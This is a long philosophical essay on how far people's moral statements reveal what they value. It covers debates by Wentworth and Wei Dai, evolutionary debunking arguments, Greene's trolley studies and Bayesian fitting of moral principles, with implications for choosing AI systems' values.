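One possible reply comes from Wentworth's remark to another commenter that people should work towards things they will yearn for later, even if the intermediate steps aren't appealing. Perhaps the man would feel some longing if he pictured his friend well again and ignored the drive, as Wentworth ignores his past failures when he imagines his theory. But suppose the man tries this and still feels nothing. He gets the groceries anyway, and would think less of himself if he hadn't. Most of us would say that he values helping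 his friends, and we could have inferred this from his statement "I ought to help" but not from his feelings.

Another commenter compared the gay man with a heroin addict. The addict yearns for heroin more than for anything else, and his society condemns it, so on Wentworth's definitions both men have values that conflict with goodness. Yet the cases seem different, which the commenter explains by saying that people can be mistaken about what they want to want. An addict who says he doesn't want to want heroin is right, but the gay man who says he doesn't want to want men is mistaken about himself.

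Wentworth had told someone else that drugs can overwrite a person's values, and that people usually have good reason to prevent this. He added that once an outside influence has become part of someone's values, that person has no particular reason to undo it. The second claim fits the girl and her clothes quite well, but it is hard to accept about the many addicts who want to stop. An addict's statement that he shouldn't take heroin is evidence of that wish, and an observer who dismissed the statement as taught morality would miss it. But both men may condemn themselves in the same words and equally sincerely, so their statements alone don't show which of them is mistaken.

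### Wei Dai's sadist

Wei Dai, who writes about metaethics and AI, objected that moral teaching can change what people yearn for. Some communists longed for communism so much that they endured extreme hardship and even torture for it. Wentworth accepted this. Wei Dai then asked about a sadist who gets great pleasure from torturing animals, though his parents and everyone else have taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth's account seemed to imply that the sadist should follow this teaching only if that would let him torture more animals in the long run.

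Wentworth first gave a practical reason for a sadist not to torture animals: the sadist may want to stay friends with people who hate to see animals suffer. He then accepted that in a world where almost everyone enjoyed torturing animals, people should, according to their own values, torture lots of them. He thought this was controversial mainly because people want to believe that their own values are the one true good. Wei Dai considered the position much less certain than Wentworth made it sound, and regretted that Wentworth had presented it to beginners without telling them how many people would reject it.

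The example is a stronger objection to Wentworth's advice than to his psychology. The sadist may well yearn to torture animals and only repeat what others say when he calls it wrong, but it doesn't follow that he ought to torture them or that anyone should help him. An engineer who identified his values correctly would still need a bridge premise, and "a system should serve whatever its user yearns for" is an unattractive one. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad cite sadists and sociopaths as a reason to doubt that AI systems should be aligned with human preferences at all. One commenter on Wentworth's post would let the sadist torture simulated animals but stop him from harming real ones, because other people have values too.

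Wei Dai thinks that both yearnings and taught morality could be sources of what he calls "My Real Values", and that he won't be able to work out what those are until he has learned a lot more philosophy. Until then, he wants to keep his options open and avoid anything that might turn out to be terrible, such as denying a strong desire or committing an atrocity. He would handle the uncertainty with something like the "moral parliament" of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, in which imaginary delegates represent rival moral views and negotiate over what to do.

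On this view, the sadist's statement that torture is wrong is evidence about values he hasn't finished working out, even if it doesn't motivate him now. It could be a norm he would adopt on reflection, or something he was taught and would reject. Nobody can say how much weight to give it. In the meantime, it is sensible for an assistant to lean towards refusing to help him torture an animal, because wrongly refusing does much less harm than wrongly agreeing.

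### Other uses of "good" and "human values"

Wentworth's definition of goodness as whatever people tell one another to value doesn't fit everyone's use of the word. One commenter uses "good" to propose what the norms should be. When this commenter says it is good for many subcultures to exist side by side, they are proposing a rule that people leave each other alone, whether or not such a rule already exists. An observer can learn more about the speaker from such a statement than from a conventional one, because the speaker can't simply be repeating the norm they want to change.

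*Legitimate Deliberation*, an essay from the same month, uses "goodness" and "human values" almost interchangeably for what we are really after, as distinct from what some agent happens to prefer. The essay favours a standard of good reasoning that is the same for everyone, and cites *In Defense of Goodness*, a post responding to Wentworth, for a similar notion. If "good" names a standard of that kind, people and their teachers can be wrong about it, and how much to trust a moral statement would depend on how the speaker arrived at it. The essay gives less credit to conclusions people reach while drunk, exhausted or manipulated.

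*Don't use the phrase "human values"* recommends specifying whose preferences one means and whether one means those they would have after reflection, and saying "moral goodness" if that is the subject. Wentworth replied two weeks after his first post with *The Ambiguity Of "Human Values" Is A Feature, Not A Bug*, which defends the vague phrase for two purposes. The first is to keep newcomers from arguing about which values an AI system should have when, in his opinion, the main problem is how to give it any chosen aim at all. The second is to refer to something in people's minds that isn't quite their preferences, morals, goals or emotions, and that he can't yet define. He grants that Byrnes has given "pretty compelling arguments" that his description of it isn't right yet.

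An engineer working on how to give a system any aim at all can safely use "human values" as a placeholder. The placeholder is less useful to someone interpreting a collection of moral statements, because whether "I ought to help my sick friend" is evidence of human values depends on what "human values" means.

### Values that moral statements leave out

Wentworth's list of things he yearns for contains very little that anyone would call moral. Even if speakers are all sincere, a researcher would learn almost nothing from their moral statements about how much they value dancing or food. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that it is a mistake to teach AI systems moral values first and leave the others for later, a strategy he calls "Morality First". Its supporters rarely defend it, so he reconstructs three assumptions that would make it reasonable and finds reasons to doubt each.

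Sharadin questions the assumption that moral values are more important than other values. He argues that they don't always take priority. If an action is very slightly disrespectful to someone but would improve your own life enormously, it is far from obvious that you shouldn't do it. He also argues that moral failures aren't always more dangerous than other failures. If a system were 99% accurate about the moral values in a situation and 99% accurate about what it is reasonable to believe, he would have no preference about which to improve to make it safer.

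Another assumption is that methods that work for moral values will also work for nonmoral ones. Sharadin compares this to expecting the design of a thermometer to help measure air pressure. Detailed written descriptions may be enough to teach a system about broken promises, for example, but perhaps nobody can appreciate some nonmoral values without experiencing them.

The most important assumption for value inference is that values can be learned separately and then weighed against each other. Sharadin thinks that they also change one another. A joke at the expense of a thoroughly nasty person may be funnier because the person is nasty, and the same joke about someone we love may be less funny. If so, a system can't learn what is cruel and what is funny separately and then weigh the two. Ana might say that mocking people is wrong and still love the way her sister mocks her. A researcher who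 had only her moral statements would design an assistant that never teased her.

Sharadin proposes instead to learn values of all kinds together, or at least several that interact strongly. He admits this would be much harder, because it requires examples labelled for every kind of value. It also wouldn't settle what to do when a joke is both funny and hurtful. Developers would have to decide how to balance the two and explain their decision, or let users choose.

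He presents the view that values can't be learned separately as a serious possibility in philosophy, not a proven claim, and he reports no experiment in which a system trained on morality first did worse. Some existing training may also be less narrow than he suggests. He counts helpfulness among the moral virtues that developers train for, but people who rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness presumably also reward clear recipes and good jokes. His argument is strongest against projects that collect only moral verdicts in order to learn what people value in general.

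### Condemning, impressing and conforming

Psychologists have proposed that moral statements serve social purposes that have little to do with describing the speaker's values. In Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban's theory, bystanders to a quarrel have to decide which side to take. If they all back the stronger party, he can become a tyrant. If they all back their own friends, the group may split into two equal camps and have a long and damaging fight. They do better if they all side against whoever has done something they all recognise as wrong, because they then end up on the same side without having to obey a leader, and the fight is soon over.

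For this to work, people need well-known rules about actions, and they need to condemn violations publicly so that others can join in. This may help explain why people condemn pushing the man even though it saves more lives. A rule against killing identifies an offender quickly, whereas bystanders could argue for hours over who had produced the best consequences. It may also explain why moral rules vary so much, since many rules could bring people onto the same side. But the need to coordinate doesn't by itself explain why rules against harming people are so common.

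If the theory is right, Ana's statement that "pushing is wrong" is good evidence of whom she would side with and which rule she expects her neighbours to apply. It is weaker evidence of how much she cares about the man compared with the five. Agreement is also weaker evidence of what people value, because a hundred people who condemn pushing may all be stating the same well-known rule. But a judgement that serves a social function can still be sincere. A person's anger at a thief is real even if such anger evolved to bring bystanders together.

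People may also use moral statements to make an impression. Someone might say that pushing the man is wrong in order to seem kind, or that it is fine in order to seem tough-minded. A researcher therefore can't correct for this distortion by assuming that people always exaggerate their gentleness, because someone applying for a job as a general might exaggerate their toughness.

The wish to conform could also distort answers. Suppose Ana condemns pushing when she is alone, then joins a group in which everyone else says pushing is fine, and she says the same. The researcher can't tell from this whether the group changed her mind or she is only going along with it. The difference matters for inferring her values, because her new answer reports what she thinks only if she has changed her mind.

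Asking people again in private helps separate what they call good from what they value. Suppose 80 people out of 100 condemn an act in front of their neighbours, but only 55 of those 80 do so anonymously. Then 25 of the 80 public condemnations, nearly a third, seem to have depended on the audience. The speaker model could include this figure directly, as long as the researcher doesn't apply it to other subjects or other neighbours. Anonymity won't remove every influence, because people also like to think well of themselves.

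### Telling an internalised norm from a repeated one

A person who has internalised a norm and one who only repeats it may say the same thing, so the researcher needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as what they do when they would benefit from breaking the norm and nobody would find out. Suppose that 90% of people who have internalised the norm against stealing say that stealing is wrong, and so do 80% of those who haven't. If the two groups are equally large, hearing a man say it raises the probability that he has internalised the norm from 50% to only 53%. Suppose also that 70% of the first group would return a lost wallet full of cash when no one was watching, compared with 30% of the second, regardless of what they said. If he also returns the wallet, the probability rises to 72%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an unobserved act can be much stronger evidence than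 a statement that someone has internalised a norm.

The wallet test can also mislead, because someone may keep the money, feel terrible for a month and then send it back. Researchers could therefore ask how people feel after breaking a norm in secret. Guilt suggests that they hold the norm themselves, whereas relief at getting away with it suggests that they were mainly afraid of other people. This resembles Wentworth's question about whether the girl longs for the clothes or for her friends' approval. The method still relies on self-reports, and people may give the answer they know sounds better.

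Unfamiliar cases can also help show whether someone holds a value or merely repeats it. A child who only recites "don't steal" may not know whether it covers using a neighbour's internet connection, while one who cares about what belongs to other people can usually give a sensible answer. But a person can understand a norm thoroughly without caring about it, as an anthropologist or a confidence trickster might. Extending the norm to new cases shows that he understands it, and the researcher needs other evidence that he minds when people break it.

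One way to test whether a norm is a person's own is to ask whether she would keep it if everyone around her dropped it. If Ana says she would still refuse to push the man in a country where everybody approved of it, that is some evidence that the norm is her own. But the test is too strict for Byrnes's girl, who will probably stop liking giant sweatpants once the older teenagers do, and will be sincere both before and after. When someone changes her mind about a norm like this, it shows whom she admires, but it doesn't show that she was pretending.

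The gay man who condemns himself might pass all of these tests. He may say the same things in private as in public, feel guilty about secret desires, and give up hope of a relationship to follow the norm, which would make it hard to deny that he has internalised it. If he later moved to a town where people accepted him, he might drop the norm within a year, and he would probably say he had found out what he had wanted all along. His old neighbours would say the town had corrupted him. To decide between these accounts, a researcher would have to look at how he came to hold each view, including whether anyone had frightened him, lied to him or kept him from hearing the other side.

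## When the cause of a judgement discredits it

If Ana learned that she condemns pushing only because a hypnotist told her to, she would probably stop relying on her verdict, even though it could still be correct. Most moral judgements have more ordinary causes, such as upbringing, emotion and natural selection. Rawls thought such causes did not matter to his method of drawing principles from judgements. Many other philosophers think some causes should lower our confidence in the judgements they produce, and a few think this is true of the causes of all moral judgements.

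### Protons and a burning cat

In *Ethics and observation*, Harman (1977) asks whether we can test moral principles the way scientists test theories. His example is the principle that one should always choose to have five people alive and one dead rather than five dead and one alive. The principle seems right when a doctor can save either one badly injured patient or five others, but wrong when a doctor could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man for his organs. This compares the principle with our feelings about imagined cases, and Harman wants to know whether we can also test it against something outside us.

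Suppose a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of her thought includes a proton that left the trail. Her training is also part of the explanation, but if it alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence of a proton. According to a handout from Harvard University (2022), a fact supports a claim in this way if the claim is part of the best explanation of the fact.

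Suppose you turn a corner, see some children pour petrol on a cat and set fire to it, and think at once that this is wrong. To explain your thought, we have to assume that there are children and a cat, and that you object to cruelty, but we don't seem to need to assume that burning the cat really is wrong. The wrongness might help to explain what you saw if the children burned the cat because doing so was wrong, but Harman replies that their belief that it was wrong would explain what they did just as well.

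Harman points out that "observation" can mean either what you thought (that burning the cat is wrong) or the event of your thinking it. If we accept what you thought, it supports the principle that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong, and we are using your judgement as a premise. Harman's doubt is about the event, which seems to be evidence only about you.

We can't see the number 12 either, but physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations indirectly support the mathematics. Harman thinks nobody needs purely moral assumptions to explain observations, but he doesn't conclude that there are no moral facts. Claims about the average American never explain what we observe about a particular American, yet observing particular Americans gives us evidence for those claims. Moral facts might likewise be made up of more ordinary facts.

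### Sturgeon's reply

The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon thinks that moral facts do explain things. His test, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) describes it, is that if a fact is irrelevant to why something happened, the thing would have happened without it. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would have lacked the racism and paranoia that led him to order the extermination of the Jews, so he would not have given the order. If slavery in the United States had been less bad, it would have caused less suffering, and the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly.

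Your judgement that the children are wrong to burn the cat passes the same test. If they had not been acting wrongly, they would have been doing something else, such as washing the cat, and you would not have condemned them. But a man who hates children and condemns whatever they do would have condemned the washing too, so the wrongness of burning the cat doesn't explain his judgement.

Harman may instead have meant a comparison with a case in which the children and the cat's agony are the same but the act isn't wrong. You would still have thought it wrong. Sturgeon accepts this but says the same is true of the physicist. If her theory were badly mistaken and such trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still have thought she saw a proton. So moral facts and protons either both pass the test or both fail it.

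One could still object that the cat's suffering is enough to explain your reaction, so wrongness isn't needed. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare respond with the example of a pigeon that pecks at a crimson dot. The crimson colour was enough to cause the peck, but that doesn't make the dot's redness irrelevant, since the pigeon may peck at any shade of red. Similarly, you may react to many kinds of wrong acts, including burning a cat. The slides also question Harman's rule. Staying in the sun too long today is evidence of sunburn tomorrow, though tomorrow's sunburn explains nothing that happens today.

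The comparison with the pigeon works only if we already accept that acts like burning a cat are wrong, just as we accept that crimson things are red. Sturgeon relies on such moral assumptions throughout, for example that nobody who ordered such a massacre could be a decent person. Almost everyone will grant him that assumption, so Harman's argument does little to discredit moral judgements where the background assumptions are secure. It casts more doubt on the footbridge verdict, because people disagree about which features of the case make an act wrong.

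### The form of a debunking argument

Dale and Saad illustrate the usual form of a debunking argument with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true (one species of baobab is in fact native there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Applied to a moral judgement, the argument runs:

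1. Cause C produced the judgement.
2. C does not track moral truth, meaning that it would tend to produce the judgement whether or not the judgement was correct.
3. So the judgement deserves less weight than it seemed to.

Evidence from psychology or history can support the claim about the cause. The claim about tracking is harder to support, because we cannot easily tell whether a cause leads people towards the truth unless we have some idea of what the truth is. Even if both claims hold, the judgement may still be correct.

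The more of a judgement is due to C, the more weight it loses. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that Ana condemns 90% of wrong acts and 30% of permissible ones, so her verdict raises the probability that pushing is wrong from 50% to 75%. We then learn that half of her verdicts come instead from a reflex that condemns 90% of acts of both kinds. Overall, she condemns 90% of wrong acts and 60% of permissible ones, so her verdict raises the probability to only 60%. If all her verdicts came from the reflex, the probability would stay at 50%.

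### Greene and Singer on pushing

Greene's brain scans, described earlier, linked "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge case to emotion, which suggests that emotion is a cause of the footbridge verdict. The scans also showed less activity in areas associated with working memory during these dilemmas. A second experiment repeated most of the first one's results, though one of the working-memory areas no longer showed a difference. People who approved of the harmful act were slower to respond only in personal dilemmas. A follow-up, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), found that areas associated with abstract reasoning and self-control were involved when people resolved difficult personal dilemmas.

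The general idea has held up better than the original evidence for it. *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (McGuire and colleagues, 2009) traced the difference in response times to a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone quickly rejected the proposed act. Without those dilemmas, the difference disappeared. But in a 2008 experiment by Greene's group, having to watch for a particular digit while judging slowed only the judgements that approved of sacrificing someone. Other researchers found that six patients with damage to a brain area involved in emotion were unusually willing to approve of acts like pushing the man.

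Greene's group also tried to identify what people react to. In one experiment, about three in ten participants approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, while about six in ten approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. Both acts use his body to stop the trolley, so the objection to using him can't explain the difference. The use of physical force seems to matter a great deal.

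Singer's *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) builds a debunking argument on Greene's early results, which Singer calls preliminary. For most of our history, people could kill one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. Natural selection could therefore give us a strong aversion to doing such things to people in our group, but not one to throwing switches. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing existed a million years ago. He concludes that our horror at pushing the man is no reason to reject a theory that requires it.

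This supports Singer's older complaint that reflective equilibrium gives existing judgements too much weight. He says a moral theory could reject all our intuitions and still be the best one, because it is supposed to tell us what to do, whereas a scientific theory has to explain the observations.

The debunking argument removes an objection to pushing the man, but it doesn't show that we should push him. Singer's case for pushing him relies on the claim that one death is a lesser tragedy than five. A critic may ask why the debunking argument doesn't also discredit this claim, since natural selection presumably also explains why we think death is bad. Hauskeller (2015) quotes Singer's answer that the claim, if it is an intuition at all, is a "rational intuition" that comes from looking at the situation impartially.

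Natural selection plausibly didn't give us impartial concern for strangers, since people who helped their own children would usually have left more descendants. But this shows only that impartial concern has some other cause. We would still have to ask whether that cause tracks moral truth, and Singer's opponents could call their own principles rational intuitions too.

### Whether the brain scans do any work

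Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, argues that Greene and Singer face a dilemma. If they say that the judgement against pushing is unreliable because emotion or evolution produced it, the inference is bad, since emotions can be accurate (fear of a dangerous dog often is) and evolution also shaped our capacity for reasoning. They could instead say that the judgement responds to something morally irrelevant, such as physical force. That would be a good reason to distrust it, but we decide what is morally relevant by thinking about morality, so the argument does not depend on the brain scans.

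Suppose the scans had instead linked the verdict against pushing to calm reasoning. The verdict would still be suspect if it depended on physical force and such force is morally irrelevant. But if physical force does matter morally, an emotion that detects it is responding to something morally relevant.

Greene replied to Berker in a set of notes and later in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). He accepts that science needs a moral premise to reach a moral conclusion, but a premise that everybody accepts can still lead to a new conclusion. Nobody thinks that a jury should be influenced by the colour of a defendant's skin. If research shows that juries are influenced by it, we learn that some of their verdicts are bad, which we couldn't have learned by thinking about justice. Similarly, few people would say that killing someone with your muscles is worse than killing them with a switch,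 so it is surprising to find that the difference affects their judgement.

This is a good answer for the trapdoor experiment, which changes the use of force and almost nothing else. It works less well for the brain scans, which don't show what feature of the footbridge case people were reacting to. The moral premise is also more open to dispute than the one about juries. A person who can bring himself to push a man off a bridge may be more dangerous than one who can only pull a lever, and someone might raise this against the premise. But it is a reason to worry about the person who pushes, and it doesn't show that he shouldn't push.

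Greene's second argument doesn't need a list of irrelevant features. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings, which are quick and work well in ordinary conditions, and a manual mode, which is slower but can handle unusual ones. Our quick moral reactions are like the automatic settings. Evolution, culture and personal experience have adjusted them to familiar problems. Greene thinks they are very unlikely to also give the right answers to problems that neither we nor our ancestors have faced, so we should rely more on reasoning there.

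### Judgements that nobody inferred

Our quick sense of how objects move is similar. It is good enough for catching a ball, but many people wrongly expect a ball that shoots out of a curved tube to keep curving. We wouldn't want a physicist to treat that expectation as an established fact.

In *Conclusion*, Butterfill loosely reconstructs Greene's argument and draws a stronger lesson from it for philosophers. He considers premises that someone accepts without inferring them from anything else, such as Thomson's premise that pushing is wrong. On this reconstruction, fast processes produce these judgements and are unreliable in unfamiliar situations, and the cases philosophers argue about are mostly unfamiliar. Such a judgement may be correct, but it is a guess. Butterfill concludes that uninferred premises about particular moral scenarios cannot be used in ethical arguments that aim to establish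 knowledge.

He calls these premises "not-justified-inferentially" rather than the more natural "noninferentially justified", which could suggest that they are justified. The term covers claims with no justification at all, but also everyday perceptions, such as seeing that a jumper is red, so a premise isn't bad just because the term applies to it.

If Butterfill is right, Thomson can't come to know that a theory is false by relying on the footbridge verdict. The same applies to Harman's case of the doctor in Room 306. Singer's claim that five deaths are worse than one is a general principle, not about a particular scenario, but he would still need to justify it.

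Whether a case is unfamiliar depends on how we describe it. Nobody has had to decide whether to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, but most people have some experience of being used for somebody else's purposes. The philosopher Peter Railton argues that quick reactions can draw on a great deal of such social learning. If he is right, the judgement that pushing the man is wrong may be better informed than it seems, although it could reflect knowledge about the sort of person who would push him rather than about the act.

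The conclusion also applies only to arguments that aim at knowledge. A witness who is right seven times out of ten doesn't give us knowledge, but a detective should still consider her testimony. Similarly, someone estimating the probability that pushing is wrong could still give uninferred judgements a little weight.

### Evolution and moral judgement as a whole

Singer wants to debunk some judgements and keep others, but in 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street made an evolutionary argument against moral realism itself. As Dale and Saad summarise it, natural selection greatly influenced what we value, and there is no reason to believe that knowing the truth about value would have helped our ancestors reproduce, so our values are extremely unlikely to match any such truth.

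Street offers the realist two options. The realist can say that natural selection and the moral truths are unrelated, but then it would be an amazing coincidence if selection had led us to the truth. Or the realist can say that our ancestors did better because they recognised moral truths. But parents who cared about their children would have raised more of them whether or not they were right to care, so the truth adds nothing to the explanation. Darwin imagined that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A realist has to explain why we should trust our convictions more than those people should trust theirs.

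The philosopher David Enoch gives one of the best-known replies. He assumes that survival is, on the whole, good. If that is right, then because selection favoured creatures that valued whatever helped them survive, they tended to value things that are in fact good. The match between our values and the truth is then no coincidence, even though neither caused the other.

This reply assumes that survival is good, which is the sort of belief that Street says we can't trust. Similarly, the person who took the pill can't restore her confidence by reasoning that baobabs are native to Australia and so the pill happened to give her a true belief. Realists can return to the earlier comparison with memory, since we can't check memory without relying on it either. That helps them, but the person who took the pill can look up baobabs in an atlas, and ethics seems to have no similar independent check.

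Some philosophers, including Guy Kahane and Berker, argue that evolutionary debunking proves too much because it would discredit other beliefs as well. Evolution also shaped the faculties we use to judge philosophical arguments, including arguments about evolution. Realists can add that people have reasoned their way to moral views that selection is unlikely to have favoured, such as concern for distant strangers. This helps the realists' case if the reasoning was good, but reasoning needs a starting point, and Street can reply that this reasoning started from evolved values.

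Street concludes that there are moral truths but that they depend on our attitudes. In her constructivism, they are roughly whatever a certain procedure would build from people's actual attitudes. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. Nobody could debunk the rules about forks by showing that different customs would have produced different rules, because customs make the rules correct.

Some debunking is still possible. Suppose moral truth is whatever we would still accept after reflection with full information, and someone thinks wasting food is always wrong. If people would drop this belief on reflection after learning how evolution gave it to us, then on this view the belief is false, and the facts about evolution are evidence against it.

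### When the target is what people value

An evolved cause need not discredit a moral judgement when the aim is to learn what people value, not whether they are right. Suppose natural selection explains why Ana loves her children more than other people's. That may be a reason to doubt that her children matter more, but it is no reason to doubt that she loves them. It also makes it more likely that other parents feel the same, and so that the value is widely shared. For this purpose, a cause counts against Ana's judgement only if it has little connection with what she cares about.

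| Cause of Ana's verdict on pushing | Verdict as a sign of what is right | Verdict as a sign of what she values |
|---|---|---|
| An evolved aversion to pushing people | Weak, if the aversion doesn't track moral truth | Good, unless she disowns the aversion |
| A wish to seem kind | Weak | Weak about pushing, but good evidence that she cares what others think |
| A false belief that the man's body wouldn't stop the trolley | Weak | Weak, since she might approve if she knew it would |
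| Years of thought about people's rights | As good as her reasoning | Good, even if her reasoning is poor |

"Unless she disowns the aversion" is an important exception. Ana might read about the trapdoor experiment and decide that the use of force shouldn't matter. Or she might say that she doesn't care where her horror came from and that she still won't push anybody. An engineer looking for values she would keep on reflection needs to know which she would do, and can't learn that from the experiment.

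An evolved cause also doesn't show that people endorse what it produces. Selection may explain parental love, but it may also explain jealous rage and suspicion of foreigners, which many people who feel them wish they didn't. The cause can be uncertain too. An instinct against sex with people one grew up with could explain why siblings avoid sex with each other, but more is needed to explain why people condemn it between siblings they don't know. A researcher who attributes a moral rule to evolution whenever it resembles an instinct may overlook what a particular society has added.

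### Debunking and the choice of an AI system's aims

Dale and Saad ask what evolutionary debunking means for choosing the values of AI systems. They conclude that the answer depends on whether designers want a system to follow people's preferences, the result of a procedure such as a vote, or moral principles.

A successful debunking argument would remove some principles from consideration. It could also add some, because a designer who becomes less sure of her own view has more reason to take unfamiliar ones seriously. If the designer's target is people's preferences, the argument matters when people want their values to reflect the evidence, or would if they were better informed. If the target is the result of a procedure, the argument could change how people vote, who gets a vote, or which procedure seems fair. For example, learning that our ideas of fairness evolved because they helped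 groups cooperate might make us less sure of a procedure we chose for its fairness.

According to the broadest debunking argument, all our values are deeply and irreparably mistaken. If so, looking for the right values to give an AI system would be pointless. Telling the system to follow the true moral theory wouldn't help, because our belief that it should would also be discredited. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so much of what we believe. But they think narrower arguments can still leave gaps in our values. For example, an argument that undermined our belief in the special importance of human beings would leave us unsure how to weigh human interests against those of AI systems.

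They also worry about how a capable system would respond to such arguments. Keeping the arguments out of its training data probably wouldn't work, because the premises are scattered throughout human writing and the system could reassemble them. If it first met the arguments after training ended, its values might change unexpectedly. Training it to accept good debunking arguments is also risky. A system that learned to distrust prejudice against other species because that prejudice comes from tribal feeling might go on to reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason.

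Dale and Saad think a system should err towards changing its values too little, because responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while responding correctly won't by itself make a dangerous system safe. They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. An argument that misleads some members may not mislead the rest, in which case the parliament will do nothing. People can usually correct inaction later.

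In their suggested test, three copies of the language model GPT-4 would play a utilitarian, a deontologist (who holds that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best results) and a defender of common-sense morality. The researchers would give them made-up evidence that our belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected with any moral truth. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. If the vote had to be unanimous, one vote against would stop the killing.

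Dale and Saad report no results, and it isn't clear how different the members would be. Three copies of one model have learned from the same text, so they may make the same mistake even if they are instructed to disagree about ethics. Dale and Saad also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe, as when a car is travelling down a motorway.

### Evolutionary psychology as a theory of values and errors

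*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on an online forum, proposes using evolution to define human values. It offers this as an alternative to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, arguing that nobody knows whether the extrapolation would settle on a single answer. Evolutionary psychology already tries to explain what people value and why. It could also provide what the essay calls a theory of errors, an account of when people are likely to react wrongly because they face something their ancestors never did.

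The essay treats claims about evolved intuitions as ordinary scientific claims about human beings, and doesn't claim that the intuitions are morally true. It also doesn't assume that they rank every possible outcome. They are clear about whether AI should kill all humans, vague about many other questions, and almost no help with questions about the moons of Jupiter. Many different sets of goals would therefore be compatible with them, and people would disagree about whether the borderline ones are acceptable.

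The theory of errors is the weakest part of the proposal. The essay calls a reaction mistaken when it is maladaptive, roughly meaning that it tends to reduce a person's success in passing on her genes, and gives the comparison of eating so much sugar that one dies of diabetes. Most of us do think that would be a mistake, but because we don't want to be ill. Using contraception can also reduce the number of someone's descendants, and people who use it are usually doing exactly what they want. A system that treated everything maladaptive as an error would promote reproductive success at the expense of the values evolution gave us. To avoid this, its designers would have to decide which maladaptive choices are errors by consulting what people care about, which the theory was supposed to define.

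The essay's main example is sympathy for AI systems. It argues that our moral feelings evolved to help us cooperate with other evolved creatures, so extending them to a machine we built is a category error, and a dangerous one if it leads us to give power to systems whose aims we can't trust. Dale and Saad consider almost the same history but suggest that it could discredit our indifference to digital minds instead. If people turned out to be biased against such minds because of the opportunities for cooperation that our ancestors had, they say, that would undermine our reasons for excluding them.

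## Fitting principles when some judgements are mistaken

Even after we set aside judgements with suspect causes, some of the rest will probably be wrong, and we won't know which. A principle that matches every judgement will match the mistakes too.

Scientists have the same problem with measurements. Suppose a student hangs seven different weights from a spring and measures how far it stretches each time. Her ruler is slightly unreliable, so the points on her graph lie near a straight line but not on it. She can draw a curve with enough bends to pass through all seven points. But the bends come from her measurement errors, so the curve will probably predict the stretch for an eighth weight worse than a straight line would. Statisticians call this overfitting. The opposite mistake is to insist on a straight line when the spring behaves differently under heavy weights.

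*Why Health Is Not Special*, by the economist Hanson (2002), applies this comparison to ethics. People's intuitions about cases are the data, moral principles are the curves, and various influences make the intuitions depart from the moral truth. Hanson uses it to explain how two people with the same intuitions can reach different reflective equilibria. Someone who expects few errors and doesn't mind complicated principles will keep nearly all her intuitions, while someone who expects large errors with common causes will mostly keep the principles he found plausible to begin with.

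Beckstead (2013) credits Hanson with the idea and develops it in a thesis on the importance of the far future. He says that intuitions are literally data, and that we should use them to revise our confidence in moral theories by Bayes' rule. The more error we expect in the data, the more we should rely on how plausible each theory was beforehand.

Beckstead argues that the standards of an experimental science apply to moral philosophy even though we do it by thinking, since they would apply even to mathematics if we were bad at proofs. Suppose we suspect that every function of one kind has a certain property, but can only check functions one at a time, with a test that fails 20% of the time. How much a few apparent counterexamples should worry us then depends on whether the test fails at random or always on the same sort of function.

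### Twenty judgements and two principles

Suppose Ana judges 20 cases in which someone could sacrifice one person to save several. The simple principle "save the greater number" matches 17 of her judgements. The other three cases involve shoving a person to his death, which she condemns. A complicated principle with several exceptions matches all 20. Before hearing her judgements, we thought the simple principle was 100 times as probable as the complicated one.

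Suppose each judgement independently has a probability e of being mistaken (its error rate). If the simple principle is correct, Ana got 17 cases right and three wrong, which has probability (1 − e)^17 × e^3. If the complicated one is correct, she got all 20 right, which has probability (1 − e)^20. Dividing the second by the first shows how strongly her judgements favour the complicated principle:

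((1 − e) / e)^3

The 17 judgements that fit both principles cancel out, so only the error rate for the three misfits matters.

| Error rate | Her judgements favour the complicated principle by | After including the starting odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4^3 = 64 to 1 | The simple principle leads by about 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 19^3 = 6,859 to 1 | The complicated principle leads by about 69 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 999^3, or about a billion to 1 | The complicated principle leads by about 10 million to 1 |

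The leading principle changes at an error rate of about 0.18. Two people who agree about Ana's judgements and the starting odds could therefore prefer different principles if one thinks she is wrong one time in five and the other thinks one time in ten.

If judgements have an error rate of e, a single conflicting judgement counts against a principle by (1 − e)/e to 1. This is 19 to 1 at an error rate of 0.05 and grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. At zero, one counterexample refutes a principle, however plausible it was to begin with. This is how a judgement works as a premise, as when Thomson rejects a principle because it conflicts with a verdict she is sure of. Mizrahi points out that a counterexample by itself shows only that either the theory is false or intuitive judgements about imagined cases are not a good way to find out the truth.

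### Mistakes with a common cause

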